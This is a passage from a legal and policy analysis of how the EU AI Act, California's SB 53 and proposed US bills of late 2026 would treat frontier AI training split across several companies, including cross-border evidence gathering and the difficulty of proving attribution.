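**A common parent.** If each subsidiary earned $150 million, the group's $600 million would exceed California's revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. But the statute doesn't add up the subsidiaries' computing power, so under a literal reading, the group could meet the revenue threshold without containing a frontier developer. A court would probably resist this reading if the parent ordered the run, since the parent then initiated the training and arguably used its subsidiaries' chips to carry it out.

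Most developers rent at least some of their chips, so a coordinator that owns none can still count as using computing power. Covenant AI's team had roughly this role. Penalties are the harder problem. In the EU, a coordinator with little revenue could still be fined up to €15 million for breaking the law. In California, it would have legal duties but face no civil penalty under the act unless its revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million.

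A loose group of volunteers with no coordinator might be an "other body" under the EU AI Act, but the Commission would struggle to fine a group with no address or bank account. The Act also covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not they are free, so volunteers who gave a model away could argue that it doesn't apply to them. The most practical company to hold responsible might then be the first to sell a product built on the model, though the guidelines don't say that it would be the provider.

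The companies could also train one after another, each starting from the previous company's model. If they did this on behalf of one provider, the European Commission would treat all four stages as the development of one model. If each acted independently, a company would normally become the provider of a new model only if its training used more than a third of the computation used to train the model it started from.

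Dogwood would add 100% to Cedar's computation, and Elm would add 50% to the total so far, so both would become providers. Fir would add exactly a third, so it would not meet the criterion, even though its stage would take the total past 10^25. But the criterion is only indicative. The underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or risks, so the Commission could still decide that Fir was the provider. Evidence that the companies had planned the sequence together would make that question much less important.

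### Getting evidence across borders

An investigator of Copse would need records from three countries. The traditional way to get them is *mutual legal assistance*, in which one government sends a request to another. Officials in the second country check the request against their own law and, if necessary, ask a court to order a company to hand over the records. A 2013 review for the White House found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests, which is longer than many training runs last.

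Mutual legal assistance is also mainly for criminal cases. The agreement between the EU and the United States excludes administrative investigations that officials don't expect to lead to a prosecution. Failing to notify the Commission leads to an administrative fine, and violating SB 53 leads to a civil penalty, so neither would normally qualify. An export control case could qualify, because deliberate violations are crimes in the United States.

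The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US investigators get some records faster. A US order to a cloud provider under US jurisdiction covers data the provider controls anywhere in the world. If Cedar rented its chips from an American company's data centre in Ireland, US investigators could get the account records without going through the Irish government.

Authorities would need a legal basis to order a cloud provider to hand over customer records. An agency with the right subpoena power can obtain a customer's name, address and source of payment. Getting more detailed records generally requires a court order or warrant in a criminal investigation. The CLOUD Act allows agreements that let foreign governments send orders directly to American providers. Britain and Australia signed the first two, but these agreements cover only serious crime.

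The EU has a similar system for its own members. Under rules that apply from August 2026, criminal investigators in one country can order a provider in another to produce data within ten days. This would help French prosecutors, but not the AI Office when it investigates a missed notification.

These orders can conflict with the data laws described earlier, which restrict what companies in the EU and China may give foreign authorities. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that an American court can order disclosure even if a foreign law bans it, with the court weighing the importance of the evidence against the other country's interests. A cloud provider could therefore break one country's law by obeying another's.

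None of this helps much with Fir if it trained on its own chips in Japan and has no American cloud provider. The Commission's best leverage over Fir is access to the European market. The Commission can ask whoever released the model to account for all the computation, and can penalise a refusal, without needing anything from Japan.

### Knowing who did it and proving it

An intelligence agency may know who ran a training run long before anyone can prove it in court. It might have an informant at Fir's headquarters or have intercepted messages between the four companies. Using that evidence in court could expose the informant or the interception method. Defendants usually have a right to challenge the evidence against them, so a government may have to choose between revealing a secret and dropping the case. American judges can approve unclassified summaries of classified evidence in criminal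 trials, but only if the defence can still make its case.

In 2013, the EU's top court struck down the EU's freeze on a Saudi businessman's assets because the authorities had given reasons for suspecting him of links to terrorism but had produced no evidence to support them. EU courts can consider secret evidence, but judges must be able to assess it. A fine based only on an agency's statement that Cedar controlled the run would probably fail for the same reason.

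Split runs are especially hard to prove because a case may depend on linking every worker to the run. Copse's total passes 10^25 only if all four workers belong to the run, since three of them add up to 9 × 10^24. If investigators are 90% sure of each link and the uncertainties are independent, they can be only about 66% sure of all four (0.9^4). That may be enough for an American civil case, where a claim has to be more likely than not, but far too little for a criminal conviction.

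Governments can take some measures with less proof. The US Commerce Department needs only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to put a company on its Entity List. This helps explain how it could list Megaspeed when the Justice Department had charged nobody. Investigators can also use intelligence to decide where to look. If an informant names Elm's cloud provider, investigators with the right powers can demand its billing records, which courts routinely accept as evidence.

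### The US bills of late 2026

In early December 2026, members of Congress had three major proposals to regulate frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. This comparison doesn't mention joint or split training. Neither does the SAFE AI Act sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). How the bills would treat a shared run will therefore depend on how their final texts define a developer.

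Those texts are still changing. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft, and on 26 November the revised FRONTIER Act existed only as a summary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). An earlier draft by the FRONTIER Act's sponsors covered companies that had annual revenue of at least $500 million and had trained a frontier model, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). If the final text uses similar wording, it would be unclear, as it is under California's wording, whether a company that had trained only a quarter of a frontier model is covered.

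According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July based companies' obligations on what a system can do. This approach is more promising in one respect, because a regulator can test a finished model's abilities without knowing where the chips were. The regulator would still have to decide which company was responsible.

The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. This could make legal attribution easier, because a company that wanted to release a model would have to come forward. An unapproved release would be illegal regardless of how the companies had divided the training. The Act would help less with a model that its developers did not release.

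The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might learn of a partner's share of a run. It would also let the government limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". If those inputs include computing power, the bill would need a rule like Europe's for adding it up across companies. According to Hashim and colleagues, most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

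A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the government order the most powerful systems to be slowed or shut down. Broadband Breakfast reports that it covers systems that would cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The cost threshold applies to the system, so dividing the work among companies should not lower the total. At an assumed $3 per H100-hour, Copse's model would cost about $20 million to train and the version ten times larger about $200 million, so only the larger one would exceed the $100 million threshold.

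None of the three major bills would override stronger state laws, so California's definition would still matter if one of them passed. Other states are adding their own rules. Tam notes in *United States* that New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.
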